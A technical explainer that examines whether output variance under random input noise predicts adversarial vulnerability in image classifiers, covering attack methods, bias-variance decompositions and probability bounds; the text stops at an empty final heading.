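# Prediction variance under input noise as a sign of extreme risk and adversarial vulnerability in classifiers

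## What prediction variance, extreme risk and adversarial examples are

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to labelled examples. Adding random noise to an input makes a network's output vary, a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. A small change chosen on purpose can do more damage than random noise. It can turn a right answer into a wrong one while the photograph looks the same to a person. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. A common argument treats wide variation under random noise as a sign that the classifier will fail badly on some nearby input, which an attacker could find.

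### Scores, loss and noise

An input is a list of d numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 because each image has 32 by 32 pixels and each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1. The classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin on an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

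The loss, or risk, is the penalty that a classifier incurs on one labelled input. The simplest loss is the 0-1 error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Cross-entropy instead depends on the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. The softmax function converts the classifier's scores s(1), …, s(K) into probabilities, p(k) = exp s(k) / Σ exp s(j), and the loss is −log p(y), where y is the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 when it has a probability of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The mean loss over many inputs is the average risk.

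An experimenter adds Gaussian noise to an input by changing each of its d numbers by an independent random draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) measure how often a prediction stays the same under this noise. They run the classifier on M noisy copies of the input and take the share that receive the same class as the original. If the original prediction was right, the share that receive a different class estimates the noise error rate, which is the probability that a random perturbation of that input leads to an error. The estimate stabilizes slowly, and for small image networks they needed around 10,000 copies per input.

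The input-noise variance is the variance of the loss or the output across the same M copies. The classifier stays fixed and only the input changes, so this quantity differs from the variance across retrained models that *TPV* (2025) attributes to the learning algorithm.

Extreme risk is the largest loss over a stated set of perturbed inputs, or a very high quantile of the loss over a stated distribution of them. The maximum can be much larger than the quantile because it includes losses too rare to affect the quantile.

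### Adversarial perturbations and the attacks that search for them

An adversary who could change an image without limit could cause an "error" by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) therefore fixes a set S of allowed perturbations. The adversary picks the δ in S that maximizes the loss on x + δ, and this maximum loss is the extreme risk over S.

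Usually S contains every perturbation up to some length, which is commonly measured in two ways. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of image classifiers, sets the limits for CIFAR-10 at 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. An L2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker shift one colour value by half its range if the rest stay the same. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 rules that out, but it allows a shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 values at once, for an L2 length of about 1.7. Researchers choose limits small enough that the true label should stay the same, since otherwise a changed prediction might not be an error.

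*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes adversarial examples and errors under noise geometrically, using a classifier's error set, which contains every input it misclassifies. An input's adversarial distance is its distance to the nearest point in the error set, and its noise error rate is the fraction of noisy versions of the input that fall in the set.

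Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Computing that share exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for single-layer networks when S is a ball in one of these norms. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the inputs that the classifier still gets right. Croce and colleagues point out that this count gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on some of those inputs. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without the attack, norm and perturbation size used.

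NIST (2025), the American standards institute, sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole model, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the outputs, which may be scores or just the predicted label.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original input or a random point within the limit and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a tiny change raises the loss fastest. It takes a step in that direction, moves to the nearest allowed point if the step went outside the limit, and repeats. For an L-infinity limit, the update is x(t+1) = P(x(t) + α · sign ∇L), where ∇L is the gradient at x(t), α is the step size, and P moves any point outside the limit to the nearest allowed point.

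*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a black-box attack, called SQUARE in some papers, that uses only the classifier's scores. At each step, the attack changes a square patch at a random position in the image. It keeps the change if the margin falls, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The patches shrink over time, and the search ends when the margin turns negative or the queries run out. Although it is random, the attack is very different from adding noise, because each accepted patch builds on the earlier ones, while each noisy copy is made from the original input.

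*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a method called FAB that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the inputs that withstood the previous ones, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail.

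The reason for mixing methods is gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines this as a state in which the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Gradient-based search then misses errors that exist nearby, which creates what *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls a false sense of security.

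### The claim and its steps

Bashivan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) write in *Learning Robust Kernel Ensembles with Kernel Average Pooling* that a model with a high variance of prediction or risk on noisy inputs is more likely to show extremely high risks for data points "sampled from the same distribution", which they identify as adversarial examples. They use this link to motivate a network layer that averages neighbouring features. By risk they mean the loss on an input, whereas Mądry and colleagues use the word for the average loss over the data.

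The sentence begins with "Intuitively" and is supported by an analogy with ensemble learning, not a derivation. Averaging many unsteady predictors gives a steadier one, because the average of K independent quantities, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/K. Bashivan and colleagues therefore expect ensembles to withstand noise and other input perturbations better. They also note that attacks have broken several earlier ensembles, and suggest that the member networks may share weaknesses.

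The argument moves in three steps:

- Noise reveals spread. On noisy copies of an input the losses come out unequal, and the variance measures how unequal.
- Spread implies a heavy upper end. If the losses lie far from their mean, some of them should lie far above it.
- Adversarial examples are that upper end, because the attacker is looking for the highest losses in the neighbourhood.

The first step is a measurement and leaves little to dispute, although the result depends on σ and on whether the experimenter records scores, probabilities or losses. Inferring a heavy upper end from the spread requires some further knowledge of the distribution's shape, because variance counts deviations below the mean as well as above it.

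The argument depends most on treating adversarial examples as the upper end of the loss distribution, a step that is easy to overlook. A point "sampled from the same distribution" is one that random sampling can produce. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bashivan and colleagues define an adversarial example differently, as a point that maximises the loss within a fixed distance of the input. Random sampling may not produce such a point in any feasible number of draws. The argument therefore holds only if the losses seen under random noise carry information about losses that only a search would find.

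### Comparing models and comparing inputs

Bashivan and colleagues state the claim as a comparison of models, in which the classifier whose outputs vary more under noise should be easier to attack. The claim can also be made about inputs to a single classifier, in which case the photograph on which the output varies more should be easier to turn into an adversarial example. People confuse the two versions, but someone choosing which classifier to deploy needs the comparison of models, while someone who already has a classifier and wants to know which of its predictions to distrust needs the comparison of inputs.

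The two versions also need different evidence. To test the version about models, a researcher has to compute the average input-noise variance of a number of classifiers and compare it with their robust accuracy under the same attack. Each classifier is a single data point, and classifiers that differ in variance usually also differ in architecture, training data and clean accuracy. The version about inputs needs only one classifier and a test set. The researcher measures the variance and adversarial distance of thousands of inputs and checks whether inputs with higher variance tend to have smaller adversarial distances. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) similarly distinguishes local robustness, which concerns one input, from global robustness, which concerns the whole input space.

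Score variance can help identify the more vulnerable inputs within a classifier even when it fails as a way to compare classifiers. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten leaves its decision on every input unchanged, as Croce and Hein observe of such rescaling, so every adversarial distance also stays the same. But the variance of the scores becomes a hundred times larger, so comparing the two models by score variance would wrongly rate the rescaled one as far more vulnerable. Within each model, the inputs keep the same ranking by variance, so that ranking is as informative about adversarial distance as it was before.

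### How often failures occur and whether any exists

Noise and attacks also test different kinds of robustness, which Zhao compares. Adversarial robustness depends on whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of the input, while probabilistic robustness depends on how likely a random perturbation within that distance is to produce one. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues with formally defining probabilistic robustness in 2018.

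Han and colleagues use two inputs to illustrate the gap between whether an adversarial example exists and how often noise causes an error. The classifier is right on 99% of the neighbourhood around the first input and 1% of the neighbourhood around the second. Both inputs have adversarial examples, since each has an error nearby, but very few disturbances would cause an error on the first and almost any would on the second. If the noise stays within the attacker's limit, whether an adversarial example exists depends only on whether the noise error rate is above zero. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so some of the errors it causes may fall outside that limit.

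An input can have low prediction variance under noise and still be easy to attack. Suppose a classifier takes only two numbers, so each input is a point in the plane, and it classifies two inputs correctly. Noise moves each input to a random point in a disc of radius 1 around it, with every point equally likely. In the first disc, the errors form a thin sliver that is under 0.1 wide at the rim and tapers to a tip 0.3 from the centre. It covers about 1% of the disc. In the second, the errors are everything beyond a straight line 0.6 from the centre, about 14% of the disc. Noise causes errors about fourteen times as often in the second disc, and the variance of the 0-1 error there is about twelve times as large. But an attacker who can move an input by at most 0.5 can cause an error only in the first. If a straight line bounded the errors in both discs, the input with the higher variance would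 also be easier to attack, because the line that cuts off more area passes closer to the centre. How well variance under noise indicates adversarial distance therefore depends on the shape of the error set.

If errors fill one millionth of a neighbourhood, an experimenter who draws 10,000 noisy copies of the input has a 99% chance of seeing none. The measured noise error rate and the measured variance of the 0-1 error are then both zero. A gradient-based attack uses gradients to search for errors instead of relying on random draws, so it may still find one, though it may also miss. Han and colleagues take a small share of errors as a sign that adversarial examples are hard to find, but acknowledge that the difficulty also depends on the search method.

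Whether the frequency of failure or the worst case matters more depends on who or what is disturbing the input. Zhao recommends the frequency of failure for systems in benign surroundings, where a low enough rate is acceptable, and ties the worst case to security. One failure that an attacker can reach is as useful to them as a high failure rate. Athalye and colleagues similarly note that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

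## Deciding which variance to measure

Bashivan and colleagues borrow their argument from ensemble learning, where "variance" is a specific term in the bias-variance decomposition. This decomposition splits a model's expected error into parts with different causes. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, credits Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat with introducing it to machine learning in 1992.

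### The bias-variance decomposition

Take one input x, and suppose its label is y = g(x) + γ, where g(x) is the true value and γ is random label noise with mean zero. A training procedure that receives the training set D produces a model whose prediction at x is f_D(x). A different training set would have led to a different prediction. Let f̄(x) be the mean prediction over all the training sets that the procedure might have received. The error then has three parts:

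y − f_D = γ + (g − f̄) + (f̄ − f_D)

Now square both sides and average over the label noise and the training sets. The cross terms vanish, because γ has mean zero and does not depend on D, and because f̄ − f_D averages to zero by the definition of f̄. This leaves

E[(y − f_D)²] = Var(γ) + (g − f̄)² + E[(f_D − f̄)²]

Var(γ) is the irreducible noise. The squared bias, (g − f̄)², is the error that remains after averaging predictions over every possible training set. The last term is the training-set variance.

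Domingos extended the bias-variance decomposition to other losses in 2000, including the 0-1 error. According to Heskes, such extensions either fail to add up to the expected loss or lose properties that make the terms meaningful, for example by letting the variance depend on the label. He proves that only the g-Bregman divergences avoid both problems. This family of losses includes squared error and cross-entropy but not the 0-1 error. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) gives a short derivation that follows the one for squared error, separating first the label noise and then the spread of the predictions. For cross-entropy, one finds the central prediction by averaging the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, taking exponentials and rescaling the results to sum to 1, instead of taking the ordinary mean.

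Bagging and random forests, which Breiman introduced in 1996 and 2001, both lower the training-set variance. Bagging draws several new training sets from the original one at random with replacement, trains a model on each and averages the predictions. A random forest does this with decision trees, and also restricts each split to a random subset of the input features so that the trees make less similar errors. The average of K such models has the same expected prediction, and so the same bias, as a single model. Its variance is lower, but by less than a factor of K if the models tend to make similar errors. Averaging helps trees a lot because a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree.

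Bashivan and colleagues state that this helps only if the members have "zero or small biases". Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the members share.

### Changing the training set and changing the input

The law of total variance relates the training-set variance, which bagging lowers, to the input-noise variance in the claim. If both the training set D and the input noise ε are random, then

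Var[f_D(x + ε)] = E_D[Var_ε f_D(x + ε)] + Var_D[E_ε f_D(x + ε)]

The first term on the right is the input-noise variance, averaged over the models that training might produce. The second is the training-set variance of the noise-averaged output. Someone with only one trained model can estimate that model's input-noise variance but learns nothing about the second term.

Either term can be large while the other is small. Suppose the noise ε affects a single pixel value, has a standard deviation of 0.1, and changes the margin linearly. Training procedure A produces one of two models with equal probability, with margins of 1 + 5ε and 3 + 5ε. Procedure B always produces the same model, with a margin of 2 + 20ε.

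| | Training-set variance | Input-noise variance | Total | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.2 or 0.6 |
| Procedure B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.1 |

Procedure B has no training-set variance, yet its model is the easiest to attack. Averaging a hundred models from procedure B would not help, because they are all the same model.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) also splits the scores of image networks into a part that varies with the training run and a part that varies with the input noise. It assumes the parts are independent, so their variances add. Other papers use "variance" for other kinds of randomness. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) notes that its usage differs from the classical one, in which researchers estimate bias and variance by retraining with different seeds or data.

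Part of the borrowed argument applies to a fixed model. Heskes notes that his analysis depends only on the distribution of the predictions, not on its source. For one classifier and one correctly labelled input, the expected squared error under noise is therefore the squared error of the noise-averaged output plus the input-noise variance. If two classifiers have the same noise-averaged output, the one with more variance has the higher expected squared error. But this result covers only the average under noise, not the maximum that an attacker looks for.

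To apply reasoning about ensembles to attacks, one has to assume that classifiers with high training-set variance also have high input-noise variance, and that the loss on nearby inputs comes mainly from variance rather than from mistakes that every retrained model would share.

There is some evidence that the two variances rise together. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, added Gaussian noise to inputs and measured the variance S of the resulting change in a network's scores. Under strong assumptions about the weights, inputs and noise, and leaving out a term that is usually small, they derived

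variance across training runs ≈ ((K − 1)/K) · S · σ_x²/σ_ε²

where K is the number of classes, σ_x² is the mean square of the input values and σ_ε² is that of the noise. The ratio scales the response to a small disturbance up to the size of a whole input. They call the approximation crude, but it matched their experiments well. Across a range of convolutional networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithms of S and of the test loss had a correlation of 0.97. The result concerns the average loss on ordinary test images, and Forouzesh and colleagues state that they are measuring average-case and not adversarial robustness.

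### Which output to record

An experimenter measuring variance under input noise still has to choose which output to take the variance of, and this choice can reverse a comparison. For example, suppose that noise gives each of two inputs to a two-class classifier one of two margins, each half the time. The margins are 1 and 3 for the first input, so the classifier is always right, and −1 and −3 for the second, so it is always wrong. The table shows the measurements before and after doubling all the scores, which changes no decision.

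| Quantity | Always right | Always right, scores doubled | Always wrong | Always wrong, scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the margin | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Variance of the correct class's probability | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Variance of the cross-entropy | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Variance of the 0-1 error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean margin divided by its standard deviation | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

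The variance of the raw scores quadruples along with that of the margin. Raw scores can also vary without affecting the probabilities or the prediction, because adding the same amount to every class's score changes neither. The measure S averages the change over all K scores before taking the variance, so it includes shifts common to all classes and leaves out changes that cancel in the average. Horváth and colleagues avoid this problem by using differences between scores.

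**Probabilities.** Doubling the scores raises their variance but lowers the variance of the probability here, so the two measures disagree about whether the classifier has become steadier. The softmax function is almost flat where a class has a probability near 0 or 1, so noise barely moves the output of a confident network, even when the network is wrong. Forouzesh and colleagues compared four types of image network on CIFAR-10 and found that S had a correlation of 0.648 with the test loss when computed from scores, and 0.381 when computed from probabilities. Neither figure concerns robust accuracy.

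**Cross-entropy** is the closest match to the "risk variance" in the original claim, and it requires the label. It is nearly flat when the margin is large and positive, and close to a straight line when the margin is large and negative, so variation among wrong answers counts for much more than variation among right ones. This is useful when the concern is high losses, but the measure still mixes sensitivity with confidence. One remedy is to calibrate the classifiers before comparing them, by dividing each one's scores by a constant chosen so that its confidence matches its accuracy. Forouzesh and colleagues suggest that this could strengthen the link between S and the classification error.

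If p is the noise error rate, the variance of the 0-1 error is p(1 − p). This is 0.0099 both for a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time and for one that is wrong 99% of the time, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. The variance contains less information than p, so there is no reason to report it instead. Error-incoherence, which *The Hot Mess of AI* defines as the variance's share of the total error, calls for the same caution. A model that is wrong every time can score 0, because 0 means only that the errors are consistent.

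The **ratio of margin to standard deviation** stays the same when the scores are rescaled, and its sign shows whether the prediction is correct. It also gives the correct order in the example of procedures A and B. Procedure A's models have ratios of 2 and 6, and procedure B's has a ratio of 1. Multiplying these by the noise level of 0.1 gives exactly the adversarial distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The match is exact because the margins in that example are linear, whereas a neural network's margins are only approximately linear, and only over short distances. With more than two classes, the closest rival can change from one noisy copy to the next, so it is safer to compute a ratio for each rival class and use the smallest.

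An experimenter who saves all the scores for every noisy copy can calculate each of these quantities afterwards with almost no extra computation, so they don't have to choose one in advance. The noise error rate and the margin ratio are the most useful for comparing models.

### How many noisy copies are enough

The usual estimate of the variance from M noisy copies, with losses L_1, …, L_M and mean L̄, is

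s² = Σ (L_i − L̄)² / (M − 1)

The relative standard error of a variance estimated from M noisy copies is about √((κ − 1)/M), where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the distribution's tails are. For a bell curve κ is 3, so the standard error is about 14% with 100 copies and 1.4% with 10,000. Margins under small noise often approximate a bell curve, and Horváth and colleagues found that it fitted their networks well.

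Variance can be much harder to estimate for losses. Suppose the loss is close to 0 except on one noisy copy in 10,000, where it is 10. The true variance is about 0.01. An experimenter who draws 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of missing the high loss and estimating a variance near 0. If the sample includes it once, the estimate is about 0.1, ten times too high. The estimate is therefore least reliable for distributions in which rare, extreme losses matter.

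When a sample contains no errors, its size still limits how high the noise error rate p can plausibly be. The chance of seeing no errors in M draws is (1 − p)^M. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3/M, since −ln 0.05 is 3.0. With 10,000 error-free copies, p could still be as high as 0.03%. Horváth and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and a stricter confidence level of 99.9%, which gives a bound of about 0.007% if there are no errors. Plain sampling soon takes too much computation to go much lower, and rare-event methods exist for that purpose.

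Giving two classifiers the same noisy copies helps when comparing them, because part of the sampling error then affects both estimates alike and cancels in the difference.

### Bias and variance on attacked inputs

Several researchers have applied the bias-variance decomposition to adversarial examples to test whether the loss on them comes mainly from variance. The two main studies, from 2020 and 2021, both measure variance across retrained networks.

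Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning*, worked out what a small perturbation β does to each term. They assumed that β leaves the true value unchanged and approximated each model by a straight line near x, so that f_D(x + β) ≈ f_D(x) + ∇f_D(x)·β. For squared error, the squared bias then becomes

(g − f̄ − ∇f̄·β)²

and the variance gains the term

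2 E[(f_D − f̄)(∇f_D − ∇f̄)·β]

An attack changes the bias through the average gradient, which reflects what the retrained models have in common. It changes the variance only if their gradients differ. In the example above, every model from procedure B has the same slope, so an attack raises the bias and leaves the variance at zero.

They then attacked three ResNets and a MobileNetV2, all common image networks, on CIFAR-10 and the similar but harder CIFAR-100. They trained each network with five random seeds, which is enough for only a rough estimate of variance. As the attacks grew stronger, the variance of the accuracy across seeds first rose and then fell, because every copy's accuracy approached zero. The variance of the loss kept rising in almost all cases, but it was small compared with the increase in bias.

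In *Adversarial Variance Attacks*, a workshop version of this work, Aboutalebi, Shafiee and colleagues designed an attack that pushes a network's output away from the average output of several retrained networks. They compared it with PGD on a network trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD cut accuracy to 36.54% with a variance of 7.30, while the new attack left accuracy at 69.11% with a variance of 29.50. PGD thus did more damage but produced much less disagreement between retrained networks. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

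Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, studied networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack perturbs at every training step. They split the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves and trained a large WideResNet-28-10 network on each for 200 epochs. They estimated the variance from the two networks' disagreement on each test image, then subtracted it from the mean squared error to get the bias. The training attack was 10-step PGD with L-infinity limits from 0 to 20/255. They also ran the experiment on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with limits up to 16/255.

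On unperturbed test images, the bias rose steadily with the training limit and made up most of the error. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the "robust interpolation threshold", the smallest limit at which the network errs on more than 2% of its attacked training images. The pattern also held for L2 attacks, for cross-entropy, and for training with fresh Gaussian noise at each step. When noise was instead added to the training images only once, before training began, both bias and variance rose steadily with the noise.

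Yu and colleagues also split the error on attacked test images into bias and variance, attacking each network separately with 20-step PGD. The variance was small relative to the bias at every attack size they tried. Their bias term includes any label noise, which they did not estimate separately, but attacking the input does not increase label noise.

Later work has mostly supported the result for attacked images. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) also found that bias was the main part of the error under attack and variance was low, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On unperturbed images, however, variance was the larger part, which contradicts Yu and colleagues.

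Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, found that in ensembles of deep networks the squared bias and the variance are approximately equal on each correctly classified input. Variance could therefore be a useful sign of bias on a given input, even if it accounts for little of the error under attack. However, this finding concerns ordinary inputs and may not extend to attacked ones.

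*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a theoretical case in which a model fits the noise in its training data and still predicts new data well, but its adversarial risk becomes very large even though the true function is robust. This noise differs between training sets, so its effect on the model is a form of training-set variance. That variance can do little harm on ordinary inputs but cause large errors when an attacker chooses the direction of the perturbation.

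If variance caused most of the loss under attack, averaging retrained networks would remove most of it. The measurements by Yu and colleagues suggest that a large loss would remain, which weakens the analogy with bagging. But they don't show how much an ensemble would help, because the calculation uses a separate perturbation tailored to each network. Attacking an ensemble is harder because a single perturbation has to work against all its networks.

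These studies also leave open whether input-noise variance is a good warning sign, even if bias dominates under attack. A sensitivity that all retrained networks share counts as bias in a decomposition over training sets, but it produces variance under input noise. Procedure B is the extreme case, with a training-set variance of 0, an input-noise variance of 4 and the shortest adversarial distance.

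## Inferring worst-case loss from variance

The example of procedures A and B assumed linear margins. Some conclusions about the worst case follow from variance without that assumption, because they hold for any distribution of losses. Others require knowing something about how the scores change with the input.

### High variance and the largest loss

Suppose the loss L on noisy copies of one input always lies between 0 and some limit B, with mean μ and variance Var. Since L is at most B, L² is at most B·L. Averaging over the noise turns the left side into Var + μ² and the right side into Bμ. Dividing by μ then gives

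B ≥ μ + Var/μ

If the loss has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.5, its maximum B is at least 0.2 + 0.5/0.2 = 2.7, so at least one noisy version of the input has a loss of 2.7 or more. This follows from the Bhatia-Davis inequality, Var ≤ μ(B − μ).

With cross-entropy loss and ten classes, a loss of 2.7 is always an error, because the correct class has a probability of 0.067 and some other class must have more than 0.1 for the ten probabilities to sum to 1. The same is true of any loss above log 10, which is about 2.3. In this example, the mean and variance are therefore enough to prove that noise can make the classifier err. The misclassified input isn't necessarily an adversarial example, because it may be much further from the original than an attacker is allowed to go. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is about 5.5 from the original in L2 distance, while the usual limit for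 an attack is 0.5.

The bound depends on the mean as well as the variance. If the mean loss is 2 instead of 0.2, the same variance of 0.5 implies only that some loss reaches at least 2.25. Even if the mean is unknown, the largest loss must be at least twice the standard deviation, or 1.41 here, because μ + Var/μ is never smaller than that. *Variance bounds, with an application to norm bounds for commutators* (2009) credits Murthy and Sethi with this weaker bound, stated as the standard deviation being at most half the range.

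The bound μ + Var/μ is exact only if the loss takes two values, 0 and B. In the example, this means a loss of 2.7 on 7.4% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. Small samples limit the variance even more tightly. *The maximum variance of a finite dataset* (2025) gives the example of five numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.1. By the Bhatia-Davis inequality, their variance is at most 0.09, but the true maximum is 0.04. An experimenter rarely needs either limit, because anyone who has computed the variance from noisy copies can look up the largest loss among them. The bound is mainly useful when a paper reports only a mean and a variance.

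With a known upper limit on the loss, variance also shows how common bad inputs must be. *Clustering and Expected Seat-Share for District Maps* (2019), a paper about elections, proves such a result for quantities between 0 and 1. For losses between 0 and B, it becomes

P(L > t) ≥ (Var + μ² − tμ) / (B(B − t))

Suppose an experimenter caps all losses at 10 and again finds a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.5. Setting t to 2.3 gives a lower bound of 0.08/77, so at least 0.1% of the noisy copies are errors. Without a cap, the errors could be far rarer, because a loss of 707 on one copy in a million would produce a variance of 0.5 on its own.

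These results support the claim that high variance is a bad sign, but they don't support using variance to rank classifiers. Bashivan and colleagues compare models, and a lower bound on the largest loss isn't enough for that. Suppose two classifiers both have a mean loss of 0.2. The first has a variance of 0.5 and a largest loss of exactly 2.7. The second has a loss of about 0.2 on nearly every noisy copy but a loss of 20 on one copy in 40,000, so its variance is only about 0.01. Ranking by variance would favor the second classifier, even though its largest loss is more than seven times that of the first.

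### Low variance and rare losses

What the second classifier's low variance does prove is that its high losses are rare. Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that a loss exceeds its mean by t or more:

P(L ≥ μ + t) ≤ Var / (Var + t²)

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) gives a short proof of Cantelli's bound. Let Z be the loss minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation, and let v be t divided by the same standard deviation. Whenever Z is at least v, the ratio (1 + vZ)/(1 + v²) is at least 1, and so is its square. The average of that square is therefore at least the probability that Z is at least v. Since Z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average equals (1 + v²)/(1 + v²)², which simplifies to 1/(1 + v²), Cantelli's bound in terms of v.

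If the loss has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, at most 0.23% of the noisy copies can have a loss of 2.3 or more. This limit is far above the second classifier's true rate of one in 40,000. However, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites a 2005 result of Bertsimas and Popescu that no tighter limit holds for all distributions with a given mean and variance. For example, the limit is reached exactly if the loss is 2.3 on 0.23% of copies and 0.195 on the rest.

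The inequality is less useful when the variance is high. For a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.5, it shows that at most about 10% of the copies can have a loss of at least 2.3. If no loss is negative, the mean alone gives a tighter limit of about 9%.

Cantelli's inequality also limits the quantiles of the loss. According to *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024), the largest possible α-quantile for a given mean and variance is

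μ + √Var · √(α/(1 − α))

The table applies this to a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and compares the result with the quantile of a bell curve.

| Quantile of the loss | Highest value that the mean and variance allow | Value for a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.2 | 0.43 |
| 99.9% | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| 99.9999% | 100 | 0.68 |

Extreme risk can mean either a very high quantile of the loss or its maximum. Low variance limits every quantile below 100%, though the limit rises quickly as the quantile approaches 100%, and it does not limit the maximum. The comparison with the bell curve also shows that extreme losses at a given variance depend heavily on the shape of the distribution, which an experimenter can check only within the range of the sample.

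But high variance doesn't guarantee a high quantile. In the example of a loss of 707 on one copy in a million, the 99.99% quantile could be close to zero.

### Reweighting the noise

Cantelli's inequality assumes that perturbations arrive at random, but an attacker selects harmful ones. One way to describe a limited attacker is to let them make some noisy copies more common and others rarer. Give each copy a weight u that is never negative and averages 1 over the noise. The average of (u − 1)² is then the chi-square distance ρ between the original noise and the reweighted noise. The reweighted average loss is

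E[uL] = μ + E[(u − 1)(L − μ)]

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most √(ρ · Var), so the attacker can raise the average loss to at most

μ + √(ρ · Var)

The attacker reaches this limit by choosing u = 1 + √(ρ/Var) · (L − μ), which gives more weight to copies with higher loss. This works only if no weight is negative, so ρ must be at most Var/(μ − L_min)², where L_min is the smallest loss.

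The derivation follows *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016), in which Duchi and Namkoong use it to train models that perform well on average without varying too much between examples. Their losses come from different training examples rather than noisy copies of one input, but the algebra is the same. Their formula contains √(2ρVar/n) because they define the distance with a factor of one half and divide its limit by the number of examples n. They also show that the attainable increase falls short of √(ρ · Var) by at most ρ times the range of the losses when the weights would have to become negative. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of optimization under uncertain probabilities, extends the formula to many other smooth measures of distance, for which it is accurate when ρ is small and the losses are bounded.

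With a mean of 0.2, a variance of 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, reweighting can raise the average loss to 0.27. If the smallest loss is 0, the formula remains exact up to ρ = 12.5, where the average reaches 2.7, which is also the lower bound on the largest loss. At ρ = 12.5 each copy's weight is L/μ, so the reweighted average is E[L²]/μ = μ + Var/μ. An average can't exceed the largest value, so at least one loss must be this high.

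The formula stops being useful as the attacker becomes more selective. Suppose they keep only the copies in a region that random noise reaches with probability q. The weight is 1/q inside the region and 0 outside, so ρ = 1/q − 1, and the limit on the average loss becomes

μ + √Var · √((1 − q)/q)

This is the quantile formula again, with q in place of 1 − α. For a region that noise hits once in a million draws, even a standard deviation of 0.1 allows an average loss of 100. An attacker who chooses the worst of 10,000 noisy copies has a ρ of 9,999. An adversarial example is one point, which Gaussian noise hits with probability zero, so its ρ is infinite and the variance places no limit on its loss.

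Variance is therefore the right measure of spread for an adversary who can slightly change how often each perturbation occurs. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) shows that other kinds of adversary call for other measures. It calculates how fast the worst-case average cost starts to rise as the adversary's budget grows from zero. If the budget limits chi-square or another smooth distance, the rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. If it limits total variation, which measures how much probability moves but not where it goes, the rate is proportional to the range of the cost. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far each point moves, and the rate is then the steepest slope of the cost.

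An attacker who perturbs an image moves one point a limited distance, so they most closely resemble the Wasserstein adversary. Connecting variance to such an attack requires showing that variance provides information about slopes.

### Linear scores

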